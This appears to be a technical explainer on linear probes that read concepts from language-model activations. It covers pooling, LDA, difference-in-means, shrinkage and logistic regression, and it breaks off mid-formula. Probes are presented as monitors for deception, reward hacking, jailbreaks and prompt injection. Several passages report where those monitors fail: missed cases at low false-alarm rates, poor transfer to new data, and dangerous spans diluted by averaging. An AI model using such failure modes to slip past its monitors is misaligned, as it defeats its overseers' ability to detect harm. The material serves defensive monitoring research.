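# Linear probes for concepts in model activations and their reliability under unequal class covariance

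## What a linear probe reads from a model's activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as falsehood in a statement or harmful intent in a request, from a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. The probe multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a fixed weight from a vector w, adds the products to get the score w·x, and flags the text when the score exceeds a threshold t. Training the probe sets only w and t and does not change the network.

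The method began with image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-classification networks. In the ResNet-50 network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. A layer cannot add information about the image that its input lacked, so the deeper layers had rearranged the information into a form that a linear classifier could use. When a probe fails, the concept may therefore still be present in the activations, in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

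Most probes are now used on language models, many of them to flag potential problems. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes that detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes for invented names, dates and citations. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits its scoring rule instead of doing the task. Google DeepMind uses probes to detect cyber misuse of its Gemini models, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports.

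Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed, so they add almost no computation. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors of comparable performance. Probes are not always the best detectors, though. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the model's confidence in its own output matched or beat probes at detecting hallucinations at every model size above 410 million parameters. Probes kept their advantage when a warning had to come before the model produced its first word.

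### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

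h(l) = h(l − 1) + attention output + MLP output,

where h(l) is the token's vector after block l. This running total is the residual stream. An activation is its value at one chosen layer and one token, and that is the x in w·x. Its length d runs from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. A concept therefore has no particular reason to line up with a single coordinate. It may still line up with a direction, which is a fixed mixture of all the coordinates, and w·x measures how far an activation x extends along the direction w.

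### From many tokens to one score

A text of 200 tokens yields 200 activations at each layer, and the probe has to return one score.

One option is to use only the last token's activations, since attention has by then carried information forward from the rest of the text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) based a similar choice on an experiment. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on two prompts that differed in one word, so that the closing statement was true in one ("The city of Toronto is in Canada") and false in the other, where "Chicago" replaced "Toronto". They copied single activations from the true run into the false run and measured how far the model's answer shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. One influential group of activations was at the statement's final word and its full stop. They used the full stop for their probes because activations at the final word sometimes clustered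 by the word itself, with all statements ending in "China" grouped together.

Another option is to average the activations over all tokens, which gives the same result as averaging the token scores because the probe's score, w·x, is linear in x. The probe can also score every token separately and keep the highest score. A single alarming phrase can then give the whole text a high score, but a long text also has more chances to get a high score by accident.

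The best rule depends on where the concept appears. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, in which much of the text bears on whether the stakes are high. The plain mean came close to the best, and the last token did consistently badly. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that the mean was weaker than any other detector they trained for jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safeguards), because the dangerous part can be a tiny fraction of a long prompt. They did better by taking the maximum of a moving average of the token scores, and also by using the last token after appending a question about whether the prompt contained harmful biological information.

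### Making a probe

The first step in training a linear probe is to collect labelled texts. Marks and Tegmark made true and false statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", using only facts the model had very likely learned. Cunningham and colleagues used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons and half harmless.

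Labels are harder to obtain for free-form text. Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each name, date and citation in a model's answer and mark the unsupported ones. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items, so a probe trained on its labels also learns from some incorrect ones.

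The builder then runs the model over the texts and stores the activations from one layer. Researchers have no standard choice of layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting on part of the training data and checking on the rest, with a different part held out each time. Obeso and colleagues attached their probes 95% of the way through the model's layers.

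The simplest way to fit w is to take the mean activation of the positive class, which the probe should detect (such as false statements or harmful requests), and subtract the mean activation of the negative class. This gives the mean difference δ. A probe with w = δ is a difference-in-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe. They also describe a version that corrects δ for the spread of the activations and coincides with linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

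The most common alternative is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability,

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

and chooses w and the offset b so that the labels in the training data come out as probable as possible. Flagging a text when p(x) exceeds 0.5 is the same as setting the threshold on w·x at −b. Logistic regression makes no assumption about the shape of either class. The fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Trouble starts when some flat boundary separates the training texts perfectly, as one easily can when d is large: the fit then keeps improving as w grows longer, without end. Builders usually add a penalty on the length of w (L2 regularisation) to stop this. Marks and Tegmark have a further objection. On separable data, unpenalised logistic regression ends up with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes,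 and that boundary can tilt away from the direction of truth when some unrelated feature overlaps with it.

The last steps are choosing a threshold and testing the probe. Kramár and colleagues use three separate sets of prompts for fitting the probe, choosing the threshold and measuring the result. High accuracy on a test set from the same source as the training data is weak evidence of accuracy on other sources. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious requests that were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, but far less accurate on unfamiliar datasets.

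The pooling rule can differ between training and use. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on single-token activations, tested them on activations averaged over whole responses, and kept the default threshold of 0.5. Averages vary less than single-token activations, so the test activations were less spread out than the training activations.

### Mean, covariance and the Gaussian

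Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Each text would then be a point on a plane, and the benign requests would form a cloud of points. The mean μ is the average position of these points. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared distance from the mean along that axis, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The covariance of the two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from the mean. It is positive when the coordinates tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

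The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. A cloud of points whose Σ has the rows (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 1) is wider than it is tall and slopes upward to the right.

A probe reduces each point in this cloud to a score, and the variance of the scores is wᵀΣw. This variance is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 for w = (1, 1), which points roughly along the cloud, and 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 for w = (1, −1), which points across it. The two weight vectors have the same length, but the standard deviation of the scores is twice as large for the first. If both classes have clouds of this shape, a given gap between their mean scores separates them much better when w points across the clouds than along them.

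A Gaussian distribution is the bell curve extended to any number of dimensions. Its density is

p(x) = (2π)^(−d/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. On the sheet of paper, the curves of equal density are ellipses around μ. The mean and the covariance matrix determine everything else about the distribution. If a class is Gaussian, its probe scores follow an ordinary bell curve with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw, which reduces a comparison of two clouds in thousands of dimensions to a comparison of two bell curves on a line. Real activations need not be Gaussian. The assumption makes exact answers possible, and the measurements have to show how far those answers hold. The negative and positive classes each have a class covariance, Σ0 and Σ1, and nothing guarantees that the two are equal.

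### Accuracy, ranking and false alarms

Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold and on how common each class is. For example, if one request in a hundred is harmful, a probe that flags nothing is 99% accurate.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids both problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the probe usually scores negative examples above positive ones. Obeso and colleagues' linear probes reached 0.87 on Llama-3.3-70B, so an invented name or date outscored a genuine one 87% of the time.

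An alarm also needs a threshold, and a high AUROC can hide poor performance at the threshold chosen. The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR) is the share of positives that the probe catches at the threshold where 1% of negatives raise a false alarm. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims in the reports of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but at 1% FPR it caught only seven of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 21 at 2% FPR and all 37 at 5%. With so few positives, these percentages are rough. The false alarms are also counted per turn, not per run, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns, so the share of honest runs that would raise an alarm could be well above 1%.

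McKenzie and colleagues' best probe shows the same gap on much more data. It is not purely linear, because it learns how much weight to give each token. Its AUROC on the development data was above 0.95, but at 1% FPR on the test data it detected only 43% of high-stakes cases.

In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on one set of 139 lies but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold. A probe can rank examples well and still miss every lie if the threshold is in the wrong place.

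AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, most of which no operator would use. The true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) measures performance only at the relevant threshold, but it is noisy because, with 300 negative examples, only three of them determine that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues compromise by averaging the TPR over FPRs from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

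### One flat boundary

The activations where w·x equals t form the probe's boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in d dimensions. The probe flags every activation on one side of the boundary, however far away it is.

Treating a higher score as stronger evidence of harm is reasonable when the two classes' activations form clouds of the same shape that differ only in position. It can fail when one cloud is wider. For example, if benign requests have Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful requests have Gaussian scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 3, a threshold of 2.33 falsely flags 1% of benign requests. But about 7% of harmful requests score below −2.33, compared with 1% of benign ones. If the two classes are equally common, a request in that region is about seven times as likely to be harmful as benign, even though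 its score is among the lowest.

A linear probe's flat boundary can miss cases when one class is more spread out than the other. A probe can also miss cases because its builder estimated the covariance from too few texts, or because the texts it is used on differ from those it was trained on. These failures are easy to confuse. A curved boundary may help with unequal spread, but it doesn't make up for missing data, and a boundary of any shape can end up in the wrong place once the texts have changed.

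## Why equal covariance gives a single linear boundary

When both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, some linear boundary has the lowest error rate of any boundary. Comparing the two class densities at each activation proves this and gives the probe's weights and threshold.

### Deriving the rule

Let π0 and π1 be the priors, meaning the shares of negative and positive texts among those the probe will see, and let p0 and p1 be the densities of their activations. Among texts with activations close to x, positives and negatives occur in the ratio π1p1(x) to π0p0(x). Choosing the more common class at every x gives the lowest possible error rate, because any other choice at some x trades fewer errors for more. After taking logarithms, the rule is to flag x when

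log(p1(x) / p0(x)) > log(π0 / π1).

The left side is the log-likelihood ratio. Inserting the Gaussian density for each class turns it into

½ (x − μ0)ᵀ Σ0⁻¹ (x − μ0) − ½ (x − μ1)ᵀ Σ1⁻¹ (x − μ1) + ½ log(|Σ0| / |Σ1|).

Multiplying out the brackets produces one term that is quadratic in x, namely ½ xᵀ(Σ0⁻¹ − Σ1⁻¹)x. It vanishes only when the two covariance matrices are equal. Otherwise the boundary is generally curved, and the rule is quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA). When Σ0 = Σ1 = Σ, the logarithm of the determinants vanishes too, which leaves

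δᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½ (μ1ᵀΣ⁻¹μ1 − μ0ᵀΣ⁻¹μ0).

This is linear in x. If m is the midpoint between the class means, (μ0 + μ1)/2, the expression equals δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m). The best rule is therefore to flag x when w·x > t, with

w = Σ⁻¹δ and t = w·m + log(π0 / π1).

This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). The priors affect only the threshold, so if harmful requests become more or less common, the boundary shifts without tilting. The relative severity of errors also affects only the threshold. If a missed harmful request is c times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls by log c.

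The likelihood ratio also gives the best ranking. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in hypothesis testing, thresholding this ratio catches the largest possible share of positives at any given false positive rate. With equal covariances w·x rises and falls with the ratio, so no other score, linear or not, does better at 1% FPR or at any other rate. It follows that no other score has a higher AUROC, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*

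### Mahalanobis distance and the lowest possible error

With w = Σ⁻¹δ, the mean scores of the two classes differ by w·δ = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. The variance of the scores within each class is wᵀΣw, which also equals δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. If we call this quantity Δ², the mean scores are Δ² apart and the scores within each class have standard deviation Δ, so the means are Δ standard deviations apart.

All the performance figures follow from Δ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For equally common classes, the threshold is halfway between the means, Δ/2 standard deviations from each, so the error rate is Φ(−Δ/2). The AUROC is the probability that a random positive text scores higher than a random negative one. The difference between their scores has mean Δ² and variance 2Δ², so this probability is Φ(Δ/√2). The TPR at 1% FPR is Φ(Δ − 2.33), because the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations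 above the negative mean.

Δ is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which measures the gap between them in units of the spread in that direction. It equals the ordinary distance between the means after the activation space is rescaled so that each class has standard deviation 1 in every direction. When the classes are equally common, LDA assigns x to the class whose mean is nearer in this rescaled space.

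In *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements* (1938), Ronald Fisher, who introduced discriminant analysis, explained how it relates to Mahalanobis distance. The distance measures how far apart two populations are, whereas the discriminant function gives the direction from one to the other. Neither means much unless the samples detectably differ, which can be checked first with a test that Harold Hotelling published in 1931.

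### A worked example

Suppose activations have two coordinates, the negative class has mean (0, 0), and the mean difference is δ = (2, 1). Both classes have covariance Σ = diag(4, 0.25), so the coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 2 along the first and 0.5 along the second. The means are farther apart along the first coordinate, but the gap there is only one standard deviation, compared with two along the second.

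LDA divides the gap between class means in each coordinate by that coordinate's variance, which gives w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The difference-in-means probe uses w = (2, 1). The same formulas give its performance if Δ is replaced by the probe's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is w·δ divided by the standard deviation of w·x. For this probe, w·δ is 5 and the variance of w·x is 4 × 4 + 1 × 0.25 = 16.25, so the SNR is 5/4.03 = 1.24. For LDA, the SNR equals Δ, which is √(4/4 + 1/0.25) = √5 = 2.24.

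| Probe | w | SNR | Error, balanced classes | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide coordinate only | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 30.9% | 0.76 | 9% |
| Narrow coordinate only | (0, 1) | 2.00 | 15.9% | 0.92 | 37% |
| Difference in means | (2, 1) | 1.24 | 26.8% | 0.81 | 14% |
| LDA | (0.5, 4) | 2.24 | 13.2% | 0.94 | 46% |

The difference-in-means probe does worse than a probe that ignores the wide coordinate. It gives that coordinate the larger weight because the means are further apart there, and the coordinate contributes 16 of the 16.25 units of variance in the score. The probe's AUROC is only moderately lower than LDA's, 0.81 against 0.94, but at a 1% false alarm rate it detects less than a third as many positives.

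The two probes classify the activation x = (3, 0) differently. Its Euclidean distance is 1.41 from the positive mean and 3 from the negative mean, so the difference-in-means probe flags it, with a score of 6 against a threshold of 2.5. Its Mahalanobis distance is 2.06 from the positive mean and 1.5 from the negative mean, so the LDA probe does not flag it, with a score of 1.5 against a threshold that also happens to be 2.5. The log-likelihood ratio is the LDA score minus the threshold, or −1, so a benign text is e (about 2.7) times as likely as a harmful one to produce this activation.

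The prior can affect the probe's decisions as much as the weights do. If one request in a hundred is harmful, log(π0/π1) is log 99 = 4.6, and the LDA threshold rises from 2.5 to 7.1, well above the mean harmful score of 5. The rule with the fewest errors then catches about 17% of harmful requests and flags fewer than one benign request in a thousand. Its overall error rate is 0.9%, barely below the 1% of a probe that never flags anything. To get a useful alarm, an operator has to treat a missed harmful request as much worse than a false alarm. If a miss counts as 99 times as bad, the threshold returns to 2.5.

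### When the mean difference is enough

If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, σ²I, the clouds are round and Σ⁻¹δ is δ/σ². LDA and the difference-in-means probe are then the same classifier, because dividing all the weights and the threshold by the same number changes neither the ranking nor the boundary.

The difference-in-means and LDA probes coincide when the clouds are round, and also when δ lies along one of the clouds' principal axes, however long and thin the clouds are. If δ were (2, 0) in the example, both probes would use only the wide coordinate. The difference-in-means probe loses SNR relative to LDA when δ mixes directions of high and low variance. Kantorovich's inequality limits this loss. If κ is the ratio of the largest variance along any axis to the smallest, the SNR of the difference-in-means probe is at least 2√κ/(1 + κ) times that of LDA. In the example, κ is 16, so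 the guaranteed fraction is 0.47, and the actual fraction is 0.55. For κ = 10,000 the guaranteed fraction is only 0.02, so in strongly stretched clouds the difference-in-means probe could lose nearly all of the SNR that LDA achieves.

The mean difference δ is the change in the average activation when the concept is present. The LDA weights Σ⁻¹δ are used to detect that change against the other variation in the activations. They can be large on a coordinate where the means hardly differ, if that coordinate helps cancel noise in other coordinates.

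Sadeghi and Becker measured this difference in three language models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of directions (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, using a pooled covariance weighted by class frequency. A small λ keeps the full covariance correction, and a very large λ leaves only the mean difference δ. The best detectors of truthfulness and sentiment used λ between 0.3 and 3 times the average variance per coordinate, well below the values that leave only δ. Sadeghi and Becker also used the directions for steering, which means adding a vector to the activation to change the model's output, and this worked best closer to δ. The directions near the covariance-corrected end had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with δ, an angle of more than 60 degrees. A good steering vector is therefore not necessarily the best probe.

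### Fisher's criterion

The Gaussian model is one of three separate justifications for the LDA weights, but Fisher derived the weights without it. Fisher (1936), *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, used the sepal and petal lengths and widths of 50 irises from each of three species. As Mardia (2023) recounts in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, Fisher asked which weighted sum of the four measurements makes the difference between two species' means largest relative to the standard deviation within species. He assumed normality only afterwards, to calculate the probability of misclassifying a flower and to test a hypothesis about the species' genetic relationship. Mardia checked that assumption with measures of skewness and kurtosis and found no significant departure from normality in any of the three species.

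Fisher's ratio is the SNR. Textbooks often square it and describe it as between-class scatter over within-class scatter. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give a short proof of which w maximises it. Let Σpool = ½(Σ0 + Σ1), the equally weighted pooled covariance, and rescale both vectors:

u = Σpool^(1/2) w and q = Σpool^(−1/2) δ.

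The SNR is then u·q divided by the length of u, so it depends only on the direction of u and is largest when u points along q. Undoing the rescaling gives w = Σpool⁻¹δ, up to a positive factor, and the largest SNR is √(δᵀΣpool⁻¹δ).

The proof uses two means and two covariance matrices. It does not require the matrices to be equal or either distribution to have a particular shape.

Fisher showed two years later that ordinary least squares leads to the same direction. The regression predicts each text's class label from x, with one number as the label for each class. Its solution uses the inverse of the total covariance, which includes the spread between the classes as well as within them. With balanced classes, the total covariance is Σpool + ¼δδᵀ. Multiplying any vector by the extra term gives a multiple of δ, so the term changes the length of the solution but not its direction. In the worked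 example, the total covariance has rows (5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and multiplying δ by its inverse gives (0.22, 1.78), which is (0.5, 4) divided by 2.25.

Fisher's criterion does not set a threshold. The usual rule, which Mardia also uses, is to assign x to the class whose mean score is nearer to the score of x. This puts the threshold midway between the two mean scores, which agrees with the Gaussian rule if the covariances are equal and the classes are equally common.

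### Does Fisher's rule assume equal covariance?

Authors disagree about whether the linear method requires equal covariances. LIMSWiki's *Linear discriminant analysis* reports the common advice to use the linear method when the covariances are equal and the quadratic one when they are not. But Kawasaki and Lee (2026) write in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* that Fisher's discriminant "makes no class homoscedasticity assumptions" (that is, it does not assume the classes have equal covariance). They use it to detect instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page, and they add the separate covariance matrices for benign and malicious inputs. The sum is twice the equally weighted pooled covariance, so it gives the same direction for w.

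Σpool⁻¹δ has the highest SNR of any linear score even when the classes have different covariances. However, the resulting classifier is no longer guaranteed to make the fewest errors, because the Gaussian derivation needs the quadratic term to cancel, and with unequal covariances it doesn't. In the extreme case, the classes have the same mean but very different spreads. Fisher's formula then gives w = 0, although a rule based on distance from the common mean could separate many of the texts.

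Mardia remarks that Fisher's rule is optimal under normality, but this is true only if the classes also have equal covariances.

How the two classes are weighted in the pooled covariance matrix matters only when their covariances differ. For example, suppose δ is still (2, 1), the positive class has covariance diag(4, 0.25), and the negative class has the identity matrix. Equal weights give a pooled covariance of diag(2.5, 0.625) and w = (0.8, 1.6). If 90% of the training texts are negative and the classes are weighted by sample count, the pooled covariance is diag(1.3, 0.925) and w = (1.54, 1.08). The mix of training texts has turned the probe by 28 degrees, with no change in either class.

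### Logistic regression needs only linear log-odds

Logistic regression assumes only that the log-odds, log(p(x)/(1 − p(x))), equal w·x + b, where p(x) is the probability that a text is positive. Two Gaussian classes with the same covariance satisfy this exactly, because their log-odds are the log-likelihood ratio, which is linear in x, plus the constant log(π1/π0). With unlimited data, logistic regression therefore gives w = Σ⁻¹δ, the same direction as LDA.

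The log-likelihood ratio is also linear for many other distributions, including some with unequal covariances. Suppose the two coordinates are independent Poisson counts, whose variances equal their means. The first has a mean of 1 in benign texts and 2 in harmful ones, and the second has a mean of 1 in benign texts and 10 in harmful ones. The variances then differ between the classes, but the log-likelihood ratio is still linear, with weights log 2 = 0.69 and log 10 = 2.30, so the optimal boundary is linear too. Logistic regression would find these weights. LDA uses Fisher's formula, which gives 0.67 and 1.64. It therefore underweights the more informative count and finds the wrong boundary.

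When its stronger assumption is true, LDA has an advantage over logistic regression because it also uses the distribution of activations in each class. Logistic regression models only how the labels depend on the activations. Efron (1975) calculated the size of this advantage by comparing how quickly the two methods' error rates approach the optimum as the training set grows. For class separations of practical interest, he found logistic regression between one half and two thirds as efficient as LDA, so it would need 1.5 to 2 times as many training texts to perform as well.

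Efron's measure depends heavily on Δ. For equally common classes, it is 0.995 at Δ = 1, 0.85 at the worked example's 2.24, 0.64 at 3 and 0.34 at 4. LDA gains most when the classes are easy to separate, because few texts then lie near the boundary, where labels are most informative. Ruizvelasco (1991), in *Asymptotic Efficiency of Logistic-Regression Relative to Linear Discriminant-Analysis*, found the same relative efficiency for testing hypotheses about the weights, whatever the number of variables. Both calculations assume the Gaussian model is true. If it is false, LDA may converge to a worse direction no matter how many texts it has, as in the example with counts.

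LDA and logistic regression seem to find similar directions in language models. Ying and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and predicted their AUROC on a second dataset from their similarity to a reference probe trained on that second dataset. Their similarity measure gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more. On truthfulness data from Llama-3.3-70B, this similarity explained 98.0% of the variance in AUROC when the reference was a logistic probe, 98.7% when it was an LDA probe, and 79% when it was a difference-in-means probe. This evidence is indirect because it compares how well the probes serve as references, not how well they detect truthfulness, but it suggests that the covariance correction matters more than the choice between LDA and logistic regression.

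Efron's comparison lets the number of texts grow while the number of coordinates stays fixed, but probe builders often have fewer texts than coordinates. Ying and colleagues' estimates of Δ from training data exceed 20 for every dataset. A Δ of 20 would mean an error rate below one in 10²³, which no real probe approaches. A more likely explanation for the high estimates is that many of the training sets had fewer texts than the activations have coordinates, so the measured spread within each class was close to zero in many directions.

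## Estimating the probe direction with more dimensions than examples

LDA needs the inverse of the pooled covariance, which a probe builder has to estimate from training texts. For activations with 4,096 coordinates, this matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries, while the activations from 400 labelled texts contain only 1.6 million numbers. The estimate has no inverse, so plain LDA cannot run. The usual remedies are to replace the estimate with a simpler matrix or to penalise large weights.

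### Why the estimated covariance cannot be inverted

Suppose the training set has n texts. The usual estimate of the pooled covariance is

S = (1/(n − 2)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ)(xᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ,

where mᵢ is the mean activation of the class that text i belongs to. Each text adds at most one direction of variation, and subtracting the two class means removes two. With 400 texts, S therefore measures variation in at most 398 directions and assigns a variance of zero to the other 3,698. Inverting it would mean dividing by zero.

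Activations vary in those 3,698 directions, but the sample is too small to show it. If w lies in their span, all training texts of the same class get the same score, so the estimated SNR is infinite and the probe makes no errors on its training data. This would happen even if the labels were random.

With more texts than dimensions, S normally has an inverse, but it can still be a poor estimate of the true inverse covariance. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the builder has 8,192 texts for 4,096 dimensions. Random matrix theory predicts estimated variances from about 0.09 to 2.9. LDA divides by these estimates, so it treats some directions as 34 times noisier than others, although all are equally noisy. Even if the builder knew δ exactly, the squared SNR would fall to about 1 − d/n of its best value, or half in this case.

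Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show why small variances lead to large weights. They analyse linear regression, which gives the LDA direction when the target is a class label. Along a principal direction of the activations with variance σ², the fitted weight is

w = c / (σ² + λ/n),

where c is the sample covariance between the activation and the target, and λ penalises the squared length of the weights (ridge regression). Setting λ to zero gives ordinary least squares. A direction unrelated to the target still has a chance covariance of about σ/√n if the target has standard deviation 1, so its unpenalised weight is about 1/(σ√n). With 400 texts, that is 0.05 for a direction with σ = 1 and 5 for one with σ = 0.01. A penalty of λ/n = 0.01 reduces the second weight to 0.05 and barely changes the first.

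One large weight on a low-variance direction does little harm. A weight of 5 on a direction with standard deviation 0.01 adds no more noise to the score than a weight of 0.05 on a direction with standard deviation 1. But there can be thousands of such low-variance directions, and their noise adds up. If S also underestimates their variances, they add more noise on new texts than estimated from the training data.

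### Ignoring correlations

The difference-in-means probe avoids the inverse by ignoring the covariance, but it still has to estimate δ, which is hard in many dimensions. Suppose both clouds are round with standard deviation 1 in 4,096 dimensions, and the true means are 3 apart. The best possible AUROC is 0.98. With 200 texts per class, the expected squared error in the estimated δ is 41, while the squared length of the true δ is only 9, and the probe's AUROC falls to about 0.82.

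A diagonal covariance estimate keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all the correlations to zero. The weights become

wⱼ = δⱼ / sⱼ²,

where sⱼ² is the estimated variance of coordinate j within the classes. This requires 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million entries, and 400 texts determine each variance to within about 7%. The drawback is that the result depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the residual stream would not change the model's behavior, but it would change which correlations the diagonal rule ignores.

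Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, proved that ignoring correlations can beat plain LDA. They let the number of dimensions grow much faster than the number of examples and considered the worst case over a class of Gaussian problems. The error of LDA with a pseudo-inverse, which inverts S only in the directions where it measures some variance, approached 50%. The diagonal rule's error stayed below a limit of

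Φ(−Δ√K / (1 + K)),

where K is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the true correlation matrix. For Δ = 4 and K = 16, the limit is 17%. That is much worse than the 2.3% of an ideal rule, but far better than guessing.

The limit follows from applying Kantorovich's inequality to the correlation matrix. It guarantees little for strongly correlated activations, because with K = 10,000 and the same Δ it is 48%. It also requires enough training texts to estimate the class means accurately, and the example with 200 texts per class did not have enough. The theorem shows that plain LDA can fail completely, but not that the diagonal rule works well on language models.

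### Shrinking toward a round cloud

Shrinkage keeps some of the estimated correlations. It mixes S with the covariance of a round cloud that has the same total variance:

S(γ) = (1 − γ)S + γτI, with τ = tr(S)/d.

Here τ is the average variance per dimension and γ is between 0 and 1. Any positive γ makes the matrix invertible, because every direction then has a variance of at least γτ. Friedman proposed this in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (1989) and chose γ by cross-validation. His full method has a second parameter that pulls each class covariance toward the pooled one, which matters for curved boundaries.

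Multiplying a covariance matrix by a constant does not change the direction of w, so S(γ) gives the same probe as S + λI with λ = τγ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0 the probe is LDA, and at γ = 1 it is the difference-in-means probe. The table shows how the probe changes between these two for the two-coordinate example used earlier, with δ = (2, 1) and a known covariance of diag(4, 0.25).

| λ/τ | γ | Angle between w and δ | SNR | AUROC |
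|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 0 | 56° | 2.24 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 51° | 2.16 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 26° | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 4° | 1.28 | 0.82 |
| No limit (difference in means) | 1 | 0° | 1.24 | 0.81 |

Shrinkage only lowers the SNR here because the covariance is known exactly. When the covariance is estimated, shrinkage also reduces estimation noise, so the best γ is usually between the two extremes.

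When S has no inverse, the path starts at a direction other than Fisher's discriminant. Sadeghi and Becker show that, as λ approaches zero, w approaches the part of δ that is orthogonal to every direction in which the training texts vary within their classes. This direction separates the training data perfectly for any labels.

In their three models, the best AUROC on held-out texts was 0.96 to 0.98, with λ near τ, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The exact value of λ mattered much less. For truthfulness in Llama-3.1-8B, raising λ from τ to 10τ lowered AUROC by less than 0.01. But λ needs to be set relative to τ, because the average variance was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A fixed λ of 0.01 would be substantial shrinkage in Llama and practically none in Gemma.

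At λ = τ, the component of δ along a direction with variance e is divided by e + τ. Low-variance directions therefore get nearly the same divisor, while the highest-variance directions lose most of their weight. A few high-variance directions can account for much of τ. In Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found one principal component with a variance of 25,570, which alone adds 6.2 to the average over 4,096 dimensions. The covariance correction may then help mainly by suppressing high-variance directions, not by finding signal in low-variance ones.

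### Choosing the amount of shrinkage

Ledoit and Wolf (2004) gave a formula that sets γ without held-out data:

γ = min(1, (1/n²) Σᵢ ‖(xᵢ − mᵢ)(xᵢ − mᵢ)ᵀ − S‖² / ‖S − τI‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator estimates the sampling error in S, and the denominator measures how far S is from a round cloud. More texts reduce the numerator and therefore the shrinkage.

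The formula minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix, not the probe's errors. The highest-variance directions dominate that squared error. If one direction carries nearly all the variance of Gaussian activations, γ is only about 2/n, or 0.02 for 100 texts. Low-variance directions then get a variance floor of only 2% of τ, far below the level that worked best for Sadeghi and Becker.

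Cross-validation targets the probe's performance directly, but it uses up labelled examples.

### Penalising logistic regression

L2-regularised logistic regression needs no covariance matrix. It minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)|w|²,

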